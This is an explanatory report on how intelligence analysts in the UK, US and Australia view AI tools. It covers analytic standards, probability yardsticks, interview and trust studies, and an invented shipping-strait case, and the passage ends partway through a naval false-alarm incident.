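# How Intelligence Professionals See AI: Indispensable and Risky

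## How intelligence analysis works and where AI enters it

Intelligence analysis turns secret and open information into judgements that a government can act on. Its central task is all-source analysis, which means judging a question from every available kind of information and reporting the judgement to decision-makers. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, the Cabinet Office body that leads the profession in the United Kingdom, counts more than 1,700 analysts across government.

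The material that intelligence agencies handle has grown much faster than their staff, so they have turned to artificial intelligence (AI) to cope. They use machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples, and more recently large language models, which generate text. Intelligence that comes wholly or partly from such systems is called AI-enriched intelligence. In a foreword to *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) by Hughes, Carter and colleagues, the chair of the UK's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) and the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, wrote that without AI "we risk drowning in data". They added that questions of bias, robustness and source validation apply to AI just as they do to older sources. Many in the profession believe both that they cannot manage without AI and that it makes their judgements harder to check and defend. Both views come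 from their daily work and the rules that govern it.

### One question through the intelligence cycle

Hughes and colleagues divide the UK process into tasking, collection, analysis and dissemination, though in practice all four happen at the same time. In an invented case, a foreign minister wants to know whether Tarsia, a coastal state at odds with its neighbours, will close a shipping strait before the end of the year.

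Tasking turns her question into a requirement. Analysts find out what decision depends on the answer (she must choose by October whether to send naval escorts), what would count as "closing" the strait, and what earlier papers concluded. AI does little at this stage beyond searching old reports. The National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019), a research agenda for US intelligence, imagined a more ambitious shared system that would hold every analyst's open questions and suggest new ones.

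Software does more in collection than in any other stage. An agent in the port authority reports talk of sea mines. Signals officers intercept 40,000 naval messages a week, satellites photograph the harbours, and anyone can buy the shipping data. Speech recognition and machine translation turn the messages into English. Image recognition software counts the vessels in each photograph and flags those that look like minelayers. Triage software scores the messages by relevance so that linguists can read the most relevant first. They read the top 300 and leave the other 39,700 unread.

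In the analysis stage, a language model condenses several hundred documents into two pages. The analyst sets out rival explanations: Tarsia intends to close the strait, is holding its yearly exercise, or is bluffing to win better terms in talks. A model can propose others and look for evidence against the leading one. A forecasting tool trained on past crises may produce a probability.

Dissemination begins with a draft, which a language model may have written. Colleagues challenge it, a manager approves it, and the minister receives the reviewed version, called finished intelligence to distinguish it from raw reports. In *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), the US think tank SCSP also listed classification checks as a task for AI. It expected AI systems to take over routine work such as translation and databasing before they answered policymakers' questions directly.

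By this point, software may have processed every fact in the intelligence paper. McMahon (2024), then a serving US analyst, pointed out in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* that the analyst who signs the paper may not know where software was used. If it mistranslates a verb in an intercept, for example, the analyst sees a line of English that looks like any other.

### Likelihood and confidence

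The minister needs to know how likely a closure is and how well supported that estimate is. British analysts state the two separately. *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the method and comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the official responsible for the profession's standards.

Analysts express likelihood using terms from the Probability Yardstick, each of which stands for a range of probabilities. They prefer words to figures because few of their judgements rest on quantitative data, and "55%" would look more exact than it is. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US agencies, provides a similar scale for US analysts in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015).

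| UK term | UK range | US terms | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% | Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10–20% | Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | about 25–35% | Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to below 50% | Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | about 55–75% | Likely; probable | 55–80% |
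| Highly likely | about 80–90% | Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to below 100% | Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% |

The British and American probability scales do not quite match. A 40 per cent chance of closure is a "realistic possibility" on the British scale and "unlikely" on the American one. The British scale also has no term for an even chance.

Analysts rate their confidence in a judgement as High, Moderate or Low, based on the information they have, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. In the paper on Tarsia, they might judge closure "unlikely" and give that judgement Moderate confidence, because only one agent has direct access and naval plans can change within days. If the same estimate rested on newspaper rumours, closure would still be "unlikely", but confidence would drop to Low. A sensible minister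 would then ask for more intelligence to be collected before she moved a ship. The ODNI directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

### Rules written after a failure

The US and UK rulebooks were both shaped by the same mistake. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, intelligence assessments in both countries wrongly stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The US Congress responded with a reform act in 2004, which, as McMahon recounts, led to Directive 203. The directive dates from 2007, and the Director of National Intelligence approved it again in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*.

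In Britain, a committee under Lord Butler compared the full list of underlying intelligence, accepted and rejected, with what the JIC had concluded, a method described in the Butler Review's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004). The UK government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005) sets out the findings and what ministers did about them. The Secret Intelligence Service had validated its human sources poorly. Officials had withheld a significant report from the defence experts best able to judge it. The public dossier had not made the JIC's warnings about thin intelligence clear enough. The government's remedies included a senior officer to oversee the quality of reporting, standard terms for describing sources, a standing team to challenge JIC drafts, and the post that became PHIA.

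Sir John Chilcot, a member of Butler's committee, later led a much longer inquiry into the war. The Iraq Inquiry's *Executive Summary* of 2016 found that judgements about Iraq's present conduct had relied too heavily on its past behaviour. Chilcot also criticised the spy chiefs for failing to consider that Iraq might no longer have the weapons, according to MPR News' *Iraq inquiry chief* (2016). The inquiry thought the affair had damaged public trust in government statements generally. A witness quoted in the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002* said that since Butler's review the front page of each assessment had carried a box on the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence. Some of the British system has other origins, and Defence Intelligence dates its first common yardstick to the early 2000s.

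The UK rules are now set out as eight Common Analytical Standards, which require an assessment to be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely (PHIA, 2025). For an assessment to be auditable, analysts must keep a fully referenced version of it, including the evidence against its judgements, and record the techniques they used. For it to be objective, they must make judgements that events could prove wrong, each with a hypothesis, a probability term and a timeframe.

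ODNI's directive covers much the same ground. Analysis must be objective, independent of political consideration, timely and based on all available sources, and it must also meet nine tradecraft standards:

1. describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods;
2. explain the uncertainty in major judgements;
3. separate underlying information from assumptions and judgements;
4. weigh alternative explanations;
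5. show why the matter is relevant to the reader;
6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain any change from earlier judgements;
8. make accurate judgements, including difficult ones;
9. use visual material where it helps.

### Why a machine's output fits these rules badly

These rules cover sources and colleagues. The agent in the port authority has a file that records how he gets his information, why he talks, and how often he has been right. The naval expert down the corridor has no such file, but anyone can ask her why she thinks the exercise is routine, and she is accountable for what she writes. A model's output resembles what both of them provide, but it does not work like either.

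US officials have tried treating AI as a source. In December 2024, ODNI issued a standard on citing open and commercial information that covers AI-generated reporting, Federal News Network reported. In a guide for open-source analysts, Pangea Research compares a model's training data to a human source's access, its accuracy rate to the source's reliability, and its known failures to the source's limitations. The analogy works tolerably for an image classifier with a long test record, but less well for a language model. A language model's answer can change with the prompt, the settings or the version, so its test record applies only to the set-up that was tested.

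Even a tool that tests well can be wrong in most of its alerts. Suppose the image software detects 95 per cent of minelayers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other ships. Among 1,000 vessels, 20 of them minelayers, it will flag 19 minelayers and 49 harmless ships, so only 28 per cent of its alerts will be right. In the terms of the Yardstick, a flagged vessel is "unlikely" to be a minelayer, though the tool may truthfully be labelled "95 per cent accurate". None of these figures measures analytical confidence, which also depends on the rest of the evidence and on how fast events are moving. *Artificial Intelligence Strategies for National Security and Safety Standards* (Blasch, Sung and colleagues, 2019), an early proposal to hold machine outputs to Directive 203, suggested a standard sentence that gives confidence as a percentage, but it is hard to know what that percentage would measure.

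Treating AI as a colleague raises a different problem, explainability, which is how far a user can see why a system gave a particular output. McMahon imagines a surveillance report in which a suspected spy drives through stop lights and goes the wrong way down a one-way street. A model that condenses this to "drove evasively" has presented a judgement as a fact, which the third tradecraft standard forbids. A reviewer would ask a human author what the word was based on. A language model will produce a fluent answer to the same question, but that answer is another output and may not describe how the model arrived at the first one. McMahon therefore wants tools that cite their documents, separate quotation from description, and state their assumptions.

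People are opaque too, and agents lie, but services have had generations to learn how to vet agents and train analysts. Citations also let services handle much of the problem with familiar methods, since an analyst can check a referenced summary in minutes. The 39,700 messages that the triage software left unread are too many for anyone to check that quickly. Forecasts from a model trained on past crises have a weakness that Chilcot would recognise, because the method is built on the assumption that the past is a good guide.

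The standards also require analysts to draw on all relevant information, and Hughes and colleagues argue that refusing to use AI could itself breach that requirement. The US directive on AI, ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, left analytic bias to Directive 203, which has no specific provisions on AI.

### Terms for how people respond

Researchers use "sense-making" for how people work out what a new tool means for their job and how to act on it. (The National Academies use the same word for analysis itself.) "Epistemic ambiguity" means not knowing what kind of evidence an AI output is or how far to believe it. The analyst looking at a flagged ship faces this ambiguity until someone tells her how often the flags are right.

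Automation bias means accepting a machine's advice despite having evidence that should have led one to reject it. The analyst shows it if she reports a minelayer because the software flagged one, even though she has a clear photograph of a fishing boat. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than the alternative. She shows it if she goes back to counting ships by hand after the software makes one embarrassing error, and then misses more ships than the software did. Calibrated trust matches how reliable a tool is for a particular task. Software that counts hulls well may be useless for judging what an admiral intends.

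To tell these apart, a researcher has to know how good the tool is and what the right answer was. In intelligence work both are often secret, and the right answer may stay unknown for years.

### How secrecy limits the research

Outsiders cannot get a list of an agency's staff, so they cannot draw a random sample. They depend on agencies to put volunteers forward, and those volunteers may be keener on the tools than their colleagues, or more practised at saying what the agency would like outsiders to hear. Samples are also small. Hughes and colleagues spoke to 30 people in interviews and focus groups and observed 16 senior officials in an exercise, and they warn that the officials may have behaved differently because they knew they were being watched. Even if 30 people were a random draw from 1,700 analysts, a finding that half of them held some view would leave the true share anywhere between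 roughly 32 and 68 per cent. Interviews of this size can show what reasons people give, but not how common those reasons are.

The intelligence community often sponsors research on itself. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ commissioned that study, which probably explains how the researchers got access. The study still lists the dangers of AI at length. Sponsorship may have had more influence on the choice of question, which was how analysts should communicate AI-enriched intelligence to decision-makers. That question assumes analysts will use AI. Outside researchers can also seldom examine the tools or repeat a study on the same data. An agency that discovers its triage software buried a message about sea mines has sound security reasons to keep the failure secret, so published work probably undercounts such failures.

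## What analysts say in interviews about the benefits and dangers of AI

Despite the secrecy, researchers have persuaded intelligence staff in Britain, the United States and Australia to talk about AI. One of the most detailed accounts is by Hughes and colleagues of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Their project ran from June 2023 to January 2024 and had 30 participants from government assessment bodies, the intelligence agencies and other departments. Some joined focus groups and others gave semi-structured interviews, in which the researcher has a list of topics but lets the conversation move beyond it. Nearly all the interviews the study cites took place on four days in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT appeared.

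Participants spoke mostly about what AI might do for them. The study is unclassified and does not discuss how far the agencies had already adopted the technology, so readers cannot tell which participants had used a language model for real intelligence work. Only those who had could describe failures they had seen rather than ones they worried about.

### What analysts hope to gain

Participants hoped AI would help them cope with a shortage of time. An analyst with two days to answer a question reads the sources she expects to matter most and leaves the rest. In the Tarsian case, she would read the naval intercepts and skip the port union's newsletter, even if a notice cancelling the dockers' leave was the best clue available. Participants wanted triage software to widen the search and language models to summarise what it found. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate by the consultancy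 Deloitte that AI could save an all-source analyst more than 45 days a year on tasks such as transcription and research. Deloitte made this estimate of potential savings three years before ChatGPT was released.

Several participants said their organisations made too little use of open sources. They blamed a lack of time and the sensitivity of checking secret material against public material. An analyst who types an agent's claim into a commercial search engine reveals her service's interests to the company that runs it. Software inside the agency could compare secret reports with open ones and alert staff when a source's reporting changes, such as when an agent who normally reports once a month sends three reports in a week.

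Participants also wanted AI to challenge their analysis. A model could offer an alternative interpretation of every draft, including the minor ones that human challenge teams don't have time to review. The challenge would be weak, though, if the model had been trained on the same reports the draft was based on. Another suggestion was to use AI to review old assessments and estimate how often their key judgements had proved right. An agency that did this regularly could compare its analysts' record with the performance of its AI tools.

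### Whether an analyst may decline to use AI

Hughes and colleagues draw on these hopes to argue that analysts could have a duty to use AI. The Common Analytical Standards require an assessment to be comprehensive, so if AI finds things that other methods miss, a team that has the tool but doesn't use it falls short of the standard. One interviewee said the result could be "intelligence failure".

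In the body of the study, refusing to use AI breaches the standard only if someone can show that AI gives insights beyond those of other methods. That condition is missing from the executive summary, where refusal "risks contravening" the standard. Interviews cannot show whether the condition is met. That would take a trial in which one team worked on a past question with the tool, another worked on it without, and a judge compared their findings with what had actually happened.

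It is also unclear how much analysts must read to be "comprehensive." They have never read everything, and a reasonable standard would forbid them only from neglecting material they have reason to think is important. Triage software can cause that kind of neglect. Hughes and colleagues warn that a tool tuned to familiar patterns may search the same material repeatedly and leave the rest unexamined. The duty to be comprehensive is therefore a reason both to use such software and to check what it discards.

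It is hard to check whether the software has discarded anything important. If the linguists draw 300 messages at random from the 39,700 it left unread and none of them matters, a standard statistical rule lets them be 95 per cent sure that no more than about 1 per cent of the discarded messages are important. The discards could still include nearly 400 important messages, any one of which might mention the mines.

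### What worries them

The study's other main finding is that AI adds to the uncertainty already present in intelligence work. A model's outputs are probabilities, and they are unreliable if its training data was incomplete or skewed. Hughes and colleagues also cite research in which models' performance declined over time in 91 per cent of cases, as the world changed and no longer matched their training data.

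These problems are harder to notice because AI systems are opaque. An AI-written sentence such as "Tarsia has moved mines to the port" may combine a well-placed agent's report with a rumour from social media, and the analyst who reads it cannot tell which part came from which source.

Skewed data can reinforce itself. If the image software was trained mostly on photographs of minelayers in Tarsia's northern port, it may flag more ships there, so officers send the satellites north more often. The extra photographs show more minelayers and are used to train the next version of the software. Its confidence in the northern port then rises, although nobody has looked properly at the south.

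Anchoring means relying too heavily on the first piece of information one receives. Hughes and colleagues describe a case in which an AI-enriched report predicts an imminent attack and human analysts then conclude that the risk is lower. The decision-maker's sense of danger may still stay close to the first report. A related worry is that analysts will stop looking once they have a quick and convenient answer. Checking that answer by hand may use up the time the tool saved.

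Hughes and colleagues attribute the hoped-for gains to their participants, citing particular interviews in footnotes. They take most of the dangers from published research on psychology and machine learning, or from their own reasoning about the standards. In their table of biases, only the entry on convenient answers cites an interview. The dangers may be just as real, but the study gives weaker evidence that analysts worry about them than that analysts hope for the gains.

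Some of the caution about AI comes from interview participants who expect to use the tools and are thinking about the conditions for using them. One wanted to put "meaningful bumps in the road" so that people would stop and question a machine's output. Another used the term "context assurance" for weighing whether AI suits a problem before using it. Participants also wanted language models to cite their sources accurately.

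### From many metrics to one rating

An interviewee told Hughes and colleagues that a report has gone wrong if its reader needs any skill to interpret it. A minister should not have to study statistics to know how far she can rely on an AI output. Hughes and colleagues propose what they call "dimensionality reduction", a term from data science for replacing many measurements with a few. It works in three steps:

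1. The analyst receives the model's technical record. This includes its error rates, its precision (the share of its alerts that are right), its recall (the share of real cases that it finds), and the origin of the model and its training data.
2. She reduces the record to two qualities, the model's accuracy and its historic consistency.
3. She combines these into one rating of "statistical confidence", which helps her to choose a term from the Probability Yardstick and to write the statement of analytical confidence.

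A minister sees only the usual statements of likelihood and confidence. Participants generally agreed that most finished papers need only a statement that AI played a part. One warned that details about a tool could lead readers to give its output more weight than the other evidence.

Simplifying in this way has a good precedent, since ministers already rely on professionals to summarize an agent's file instead of reading it themselves. The proposal also leaves responsibility with the analyst, who must understand the full record before she simplifies it. But some of what she removes could change the minister's decision.

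The image software in the earlier example, where 20 of the 1,000 vessels are minelayers, could have a cautious setting and a sensitive one.

| Setting | Vessels flagged | Minelayers found | Minelayers missed | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 50% | 99% |
| Sensitive | 30 | 20 | 0 | 67% | 100% | 99% |
| Never flags anything | 0 | 0 | 20 | none | 0% | 98% |

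If "accuracy" means the share of vessels labelled correctly, the two settings score the same, and software that never flags a minelayer scores almost as well. The cautious setting provides excellent evidence for a paper's claim that a particular ship is a minelayer, but poor evidence for a claim that there is no sign of minelayers, because it misses half of them. The analyst could report precision when her claim rests on an alert and recall when it rests on the absence of alerts. The proposal does not specify which measure to use.

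The consistency score shows variation in accuracy that an average hides. Suppose one tool is right 90 per cent of the time every month, while another is right 98 per cent of the time for ten months and then, after Tarsia repaints its fleet, only 50 per cent of the time for two. Both average 90 per cent over the year, but their consistency scores differ. If the analyst merges accuracy and consistency into one rating, however, the tool that has just broken down may receive the same middling rating as one that has always been mediocre, even though she should seek corroboration for the mediocre tool and stop using the broken one.

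All information about where the training data came from is lost between the first step and the second. A classifier trained on labels from past assessments may reliably reproduce those assessments, including their errors. After the intelligence failures on Iraq, readers would want to know whether a classifier was trained this way.

Ratings in words are also hard to combine. An intercepted phone call may pass through speech recognition, translation and a summarising model. If each is right nine times in ten, and their errors are independent, all three will be right only 73 per cent of the time. An analyst who sees three ratings of "high" has no rule for calculating their combined reliability.

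The single rating affects both the likelihood term and the confidence statement, so the same weakness may be counted twice. If only 28 per cent of a tool's alerts are right, the word "unlikely" already reflects that. Lowering the confidence as well would imply that the 28 per cent figure is unreliable, when it might come from thousands of test images.

Hughes and colleagues would keep the technical detail available on request, perhaps in annexes. This helps a minister whose adviser knows to ask about recall, but it doesn't make a model without a track record more credible. Participants asked how anyone could build credibility for a system that suits only one narrow context. The proposal makes sense for a tool that does the same checkable task many times, such as counting hulls, if the analyst picks the right measure. A new language model's summary of a political crisis may come with few numbers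 to condense.

Hughes and colleagues recommended that PHIA write guidance on the subject. In 2026, intelligence leaders were still considering the wider question of what level of confidence should accompany machine-generated insights, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*.

### A junior colleague or a narrow-minded genius

Analysts disagree about how much supervision AI needs. For *SmartBook*, Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten analysts with government and military experience over two weeks while designing a program that drafts situation reports from news articles. One of the researchers worked at the US Army Research Laboratory. Nine of the ten analysts saw AI as a way to strengthen their own work. Eight held AI to no higher standard than a human colleague, judging it by whether it was dependable, open about its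 reasoning and grounded in facts they could verify.

The ten analysts disagreed about how much control they wanted over the software. Four wanted a say in everything from the choice of sources to the shape of the narrative. The other six were content to let the software work and then review the result as they would a junior colleague's draft. Ten people are too few to show how the whole profession divides, though Guest and colleagues noted in 2006 that researchers may stop hearing new themes after as few as six interviews.

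The same project tested how much work reviewing the drafts would involve. An expert analyst edited SmartBook's summaries until they were acceptable, removing less than 2.5 per cent of the text and spending most of the effort on adding evidence. An analyst who only scanned such a draft for mistakes would find few and might miss how little evidence supported it.

These analysts were more relaxed about AI than the senior officials in the Turing exercise, who wanted more assurance about AI than about other sources. The analysts also had an easier task. SmartBook works from published news and links each claim to its source article, so an analyst can check it, while an official in a meeting has to take the output on trust. The people who asked the ten analysts for their opinions were also building SmartBook, which may have made the analysts more polite.

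Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) watched intelligence experts use old systems and new AI tools, and also talked to analysts outside defence. Some analysts said that working beside an AI felt like "baby-sitting a narrow-minded genius". The software was quick and clever within its field but had little grasp of the wider situation, so somebody had to keep an eye on it. Dstl's light-hearted booklet on the research, *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), does not give the number of participants.

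Dstl attributes part of the problem to a mistaken view of how experts think. Research on firefighters and surgeons suggests that under pressure they recognise a situation as similar to one they have met before, imagine what would happen if they acted as they did then, and go ahead if it seems likely to work, rather than listing and weighing the options. An analyst who thinks this way may find it hard to explain her judgement to a system that requires explicit reasons and weights.

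Hughes and colleagues draw on a different body of research, begun by the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, which finds that statistical aids reliably improve human decisions. Dstl knows that work but objects that its experiments usually had a right answer to compare people's decisions with, whereas in much of intelligence nobody ever learns the right answer. Both can be right, Hughes and colleagues about counting ships and Dstl about judging an admiral's intentions. But if nobody can check the answer, nobody can show that the expert's intuition was any good either, so Dstl's objection weakens the case for statistical aids without showing that analysts do better on their own.

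The laboratory also tried to measure whether AI helped. Researchers can record speed and accuracy, count the useful words in an analyst's speech, track her heart rate and skin conductance, or ask how demanding she finds the work. Dstl found such experiments less useful than it had hoped. Military organisations have few people to spare for controlled trials, so the results may not reach statistical significance, and nobody knows what would have happened if the analyst had chosen differently. The booklet recommends trying tools in real settings and asking users about them, but notes that users may misjudge their own performance. Analysts who say in interviews that AI saves time or sharpens their thinking may be mistaken in the same way.

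### Whether explanations help

Nearly everyone interviewed about these tools asks for transparency, and Dstl gives a practical reason. Analysts learn about a system, as well as about the world, by comparing its answers with answers from elsewhere. If they cannot see how it reached an answer, they trust it less, and the extra checking slows everything down. Dstl's booklet adds that expensive systems all over the world go unused because nobody trusts them.

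An earlier Turing Institute study, *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis* by Knack, Carter and Babuta (December 2022), dealt with the machine learning of that time. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, the researchers consulted people in the field and concluded that the technology could help analysts sort and prioritise large volumes of data. UKAuthority reported that they also found that technical explanations tended to concentrate on the mathematics, and that how analysts handle an output depends heavily on their working context, and that they recommended tailoring each explanation to the recipient's expertise. A desk officer may get more from three examples of ships that the software confused than from the chart of error rates at different settings that a data scientist can use.

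Evidence from cybersecurity suggests that AI explanations may help less than intelligence analysts expect. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) describes how researchers worked inside a security operations centre, where analysts watch computer networks for attacks, and built language-model tools with the staff. It cites earlier research on an organisation that deployed an AI tool that explained its output. Analysts made limited use of the tool, and it did not improve their accuracy. Other researchers found that standard explanation techniques often failed people who had many alerts and little time.

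The comparison is loose because security analysts handle a stream of short alerts, while a strategic analyst may spend a week on one paper. It fits triage work better than assessment work. Still, it shows a limit of the interviews, since people can truthfully say they want explanations and then ignore them when they are busy. The 2026 project treated trust as something that develops between staff and tools over months of use, which a single conversation with a researcher cannot capture.

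### Colleagues, managers and paper files

*The impact of AI on intelligence analysis* (Vogel, Reid and colleagues, 2021) examines the US workplaces where analysts use AI, particularly collaboration, transparency, accountability and management. Interviews about a tool reveal less about the workplace around it. The Turing Institute and the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, a research centre in North Carolina, supported the work, which predates the wide use of language models.

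Their interest in management raises a worry that hardly appears in the British interviews. A recommendation system learns which documents are useful by recording what an analyst opens, how long she stays on each page and what she discards. Her manager can see from the same record how hard she seems to be working. An analyst who knows this may keep to the documents a diligent person would be expected to open and avoid the unusual one that might overturn the accepted view. The monitoring then damages the independence that the analytic standards require and gives the system misleading data about what she found useful.

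AI complicates accountability in a similar way. If triage software never showed the crucial message to the analyst who signed the paper, she may reasonably say that she judged well on what she had. Her manager approved a paper that met the standards, and the engineers built a tool that passed its tests. Hughes and colleagues make the body that produces the assessment responsible for evaluating the tool. This settles who must answer for a mistake, but it gives the analyst no way to find a message the software didn't show her.

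In *Artificial Intelligence and Intelligence Analysis*, Vogel (2026) returns to the subject after the arrival of language models and argues that agencies should address these human questions before they design and deploy AI. This is good advice for monitoring staff, because an agency can decide in advance who may see the records. Other effects may appear only after people have used the tools for a while, such as how much colleagues still consult one another once a model can answer their questions.

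*Secrecy, sovereignty and sharing* (Hammond-Errey, 2023) reports on semi-structured interviews with 47 people, carried out between 2017 and 2021 for a doctorate at Deakin University. The interviewees included senior and operational decision-makers, technologists and some outside experts. All ten Australian intelligence agencies took part, with between one and ten interviewees each. The university and a research centre for big data in national security funded the work. The interviews covered big data in general and took place before language models were in common use, so they describe the conditions into which AI would be introduced.

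Interviewees described sharing information on printed paper, on disks and through group email inboxes. They could not email or hold video calls across all ten agencies. Six worked mostly at Secret and Top Secret, and the four that joined the community later worked mostly at Protected, a lower classification. The systems are designed to make it difficult, and sometimes impossible, to move material between those levels.

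These findings suggest that analysts struggle with data being split across networks, as well as with its volume. An AI tool can search only the material on the network where it runs. If shipping records are on a Protected system and intercepts are on a Top Secret one, neither a person nor a program can compare them until someone moves one set to the other system. Hammond-Errey explains that agencies have traditionally divided their secrets into compartments so that a single breach exposes little, while big-data methods work best on data that is as large and connected as possible. Connecting more datasets makes an agency's AI more comprehensive, but it also increases what a spy or hacker could steal.

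Several of Hammond-Errey's publications draw on the same 47 interviews, so they count as one body of evidence. *Big data, emerging technologies and the characteristics of 'good intelligence'* uses interviewees' accounts to identify six qualities of good intelligence: timely, purposeful, actionable, accurate, unbiased and useful to its audience. AI can plainly help with speed, but someone still has to decide which questions are worth answering. A later chapter, *Big Data and Intelligence in Practice*, argues that big data leaves gaps in agencies' knowledge and calls for a stronger focus on the purpose of intelligence.

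### Which worries have aged

Some of the complaints from 2023 reflect the limits of that year's tools. Gangi Reddy and colleagues showed GPT-4 declining to say whether Russia was positioning forces in Ukraine, citing a lack of current information. They also compared SmartBook with a language model that could search the web, so that limitation was already being overcome. Interviewees asked for models that cite their sources, which have since become common, although a citation helps only if the document supports the sentence. The Australian systems may have improved too, as Hammond-Errey acknowledged in 2023.

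Other difficulties come from the job itself. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), a joint project of SCSP and the Turing Institute, examined whether AI could forecast events such as coups and invasions. The researchers held semi-structured interviews with people in the British and American governments who produce or use conflict models, and with academics and industry specialists. In April 2025 they concluded that no AI system could yet predict such events reliably, but noted that the technology was changing fast.

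The analysts gave two reasons why AI struggles to predict wars and coups. These events are rare and the records of them are incomplete and inconsistent, so a model has few good examples to learn from. They also depend on individuals, such as the fruit seller who set himself on fire before the Arab Spring. More computing power can extract more from existing records, but it cannot provide more past wars to learn from or reveal a decision that a leader has not yet made. Balakrishnan and colleagues thought that better data would solve more of the technical problems than further AI research would.

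According to Balakrishnan and colleagues, when people do the analysis, others can easily follow the reasoning and see who is accountable for it. But people are slow, misjudge sources, and overlook data they do not know exists. The team therefore wanted analysts to treat model outputs as data points to compare with one another, not as finished intelligence.

This advice should remain useful as models change, provided that the data points are independent. Five models that learned from the same news reports may make the same mistake about Tarsia because the reports were wrong. An analyst who counts their agreement as five confirmations would be repeating the old mistake of treating several reports from one source as independent evidence.

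Anchoring and unread material are also problems of the job. A better model may make anchoring worse, because people have more reason to accept its first answer and less practice at finding it wrong. Better triage would leave fewer important messages unread, but analysts would still have to vouch for judgements without having seen most of the material behind them. According to The Cipher Brief, analysts may now receive a machine's correlations in seconds, then wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate, someone to validate the sources and a manager to approve the product. Some of that delay is bureaucracy, but some is the checking that interviewees said they wanted to keep.

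## Incidents in which intelligence staff gained or lost trust in an AI tool

An analyst may tell an interviewer that she wants transparent tools but skip a tool's explanation when a deadline is close. Researchers can learn more about what she does by asking about a specific occasion when her trust in a tool changed. For *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, Dorton and Harper (2022) collected accounts of such occasions from people in American intelligence. They worked at Sonalysts, a US company that does research for the Navy, and the US Army paid for part of the project.

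### How the critical incident technique works

The psychologist John Flanagan set out the critical incident technique in 1954. An interviewer asks for the facts of a specific event, and researchers look for causes once they have many accounts to compare. *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)* (Dorton and Stanley, 2024) prints a shortened version of the script that Dorton and Harper used. The interviewer asks people to think of an AI tool they really trust or do not trust, and of a defining event behind that attitude. They answer some questions about their training and the tool's tasks, then tell the story of the event, which takes up most of the 30 to 45 minutes. Next they explain whether they could see why the tool behaved as it did and what they now do differently. They also rate, from 0 to 10, how much they trusted the tool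 before the event, just after it and on the day of the interview.

An analyst on the Tarsia desk who is asked whether she trusts the ship-recognition software might say that she does on the whole, but would like it to be more open. If the interviewer asks for a specific event, she might recall the January morning when it labelled an icebound ferry a minelayer. She called the imagery desk, learned that the software had been trained only on summer photographs, and has checked every winter alert since. The second answer includes a cause and a change of habit that a colleague could confirm.

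Researchers then code each story by marking which factors on a list are present. Dorton and Harper took about a dozen factors from earlier research on trust in machines, including a tool's reputation, usefulness, predictability and false alarms.

### Thirty incidents and nine naval stories

*Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Dorton, 2022), a second analysis of the same interviews, covers 30 incidents described by 29 people. The participants included collectors and analysts from several intelligence disciplines, with careers across the US military and intelligence agencies. The most prominent factors in gaining or losing trust were the tool's explainability and performance, and most incidents involved two or more factors.

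In 2021, Dorton and Harper's *Trustable AI* reported early findings, including counts, from part of the material, nine stories about naval intelligence.

| Factor | Gained trust (4 stories) | Lost trust (5 stories) |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding what the tool does, why and how | 3 | 5 |
| Usefulness for the task | 3 | 3 |
| Endorsement by other people | 2 | 0 |
| Errors and false alarms | 0 | 3 |
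| Predictability | 0 | 0 |

With only nine stories, the differences between the columns could easily be due to chance. If the two stories that mentioned endorsement had been picked at random from the nine, the chance that both were stories of gained trust would be one in six. If the three stories about errors had been picked the same way, the chance that all three were stories of lost trust would be about one in eight.

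Explainability has a clearer lead, appearing in eight of the nine stories, but the category is very broad. It covers any understanding, from any source, of what a tool is doing, why or how. In the stories of gained trust, analysts knew how the underlying algorithms worked, so they could tell why an output was wrong. That knowledge differs from an explanation that software attaches to every answer. Training courses may be able to provide some of what analysts mean by explainability.

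Nobody mentioned predictability. One participant suggested this was because submarine warfare means dealing with ambiguous information, and a sensible person does not expect certainty from a tool that makes estimates.

The naval stories also reflect the profession's view of AI as both indispensable and risky. One all-source analyst called a tool essential and said that being unable to use it would be "a mission failure". Another expected a tool to be useful until they learned that it rested on bad assumptions and saw its answers.

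### A false alarm, a search query and a silent sensor

An American aircraft carrier was preparing for deployment off the coast of Virginia when a junior watchstander reported a dangerous aerial threat to the Tactical Action Officer, who directs the ship's defences. The officer nearly sent the crew to battle stations before realising that the threat could not be there, given the range, the operating area and other intelligence. Dorton and Harper recount that the watchstander did not know the programmers had set the software to label every track as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out.

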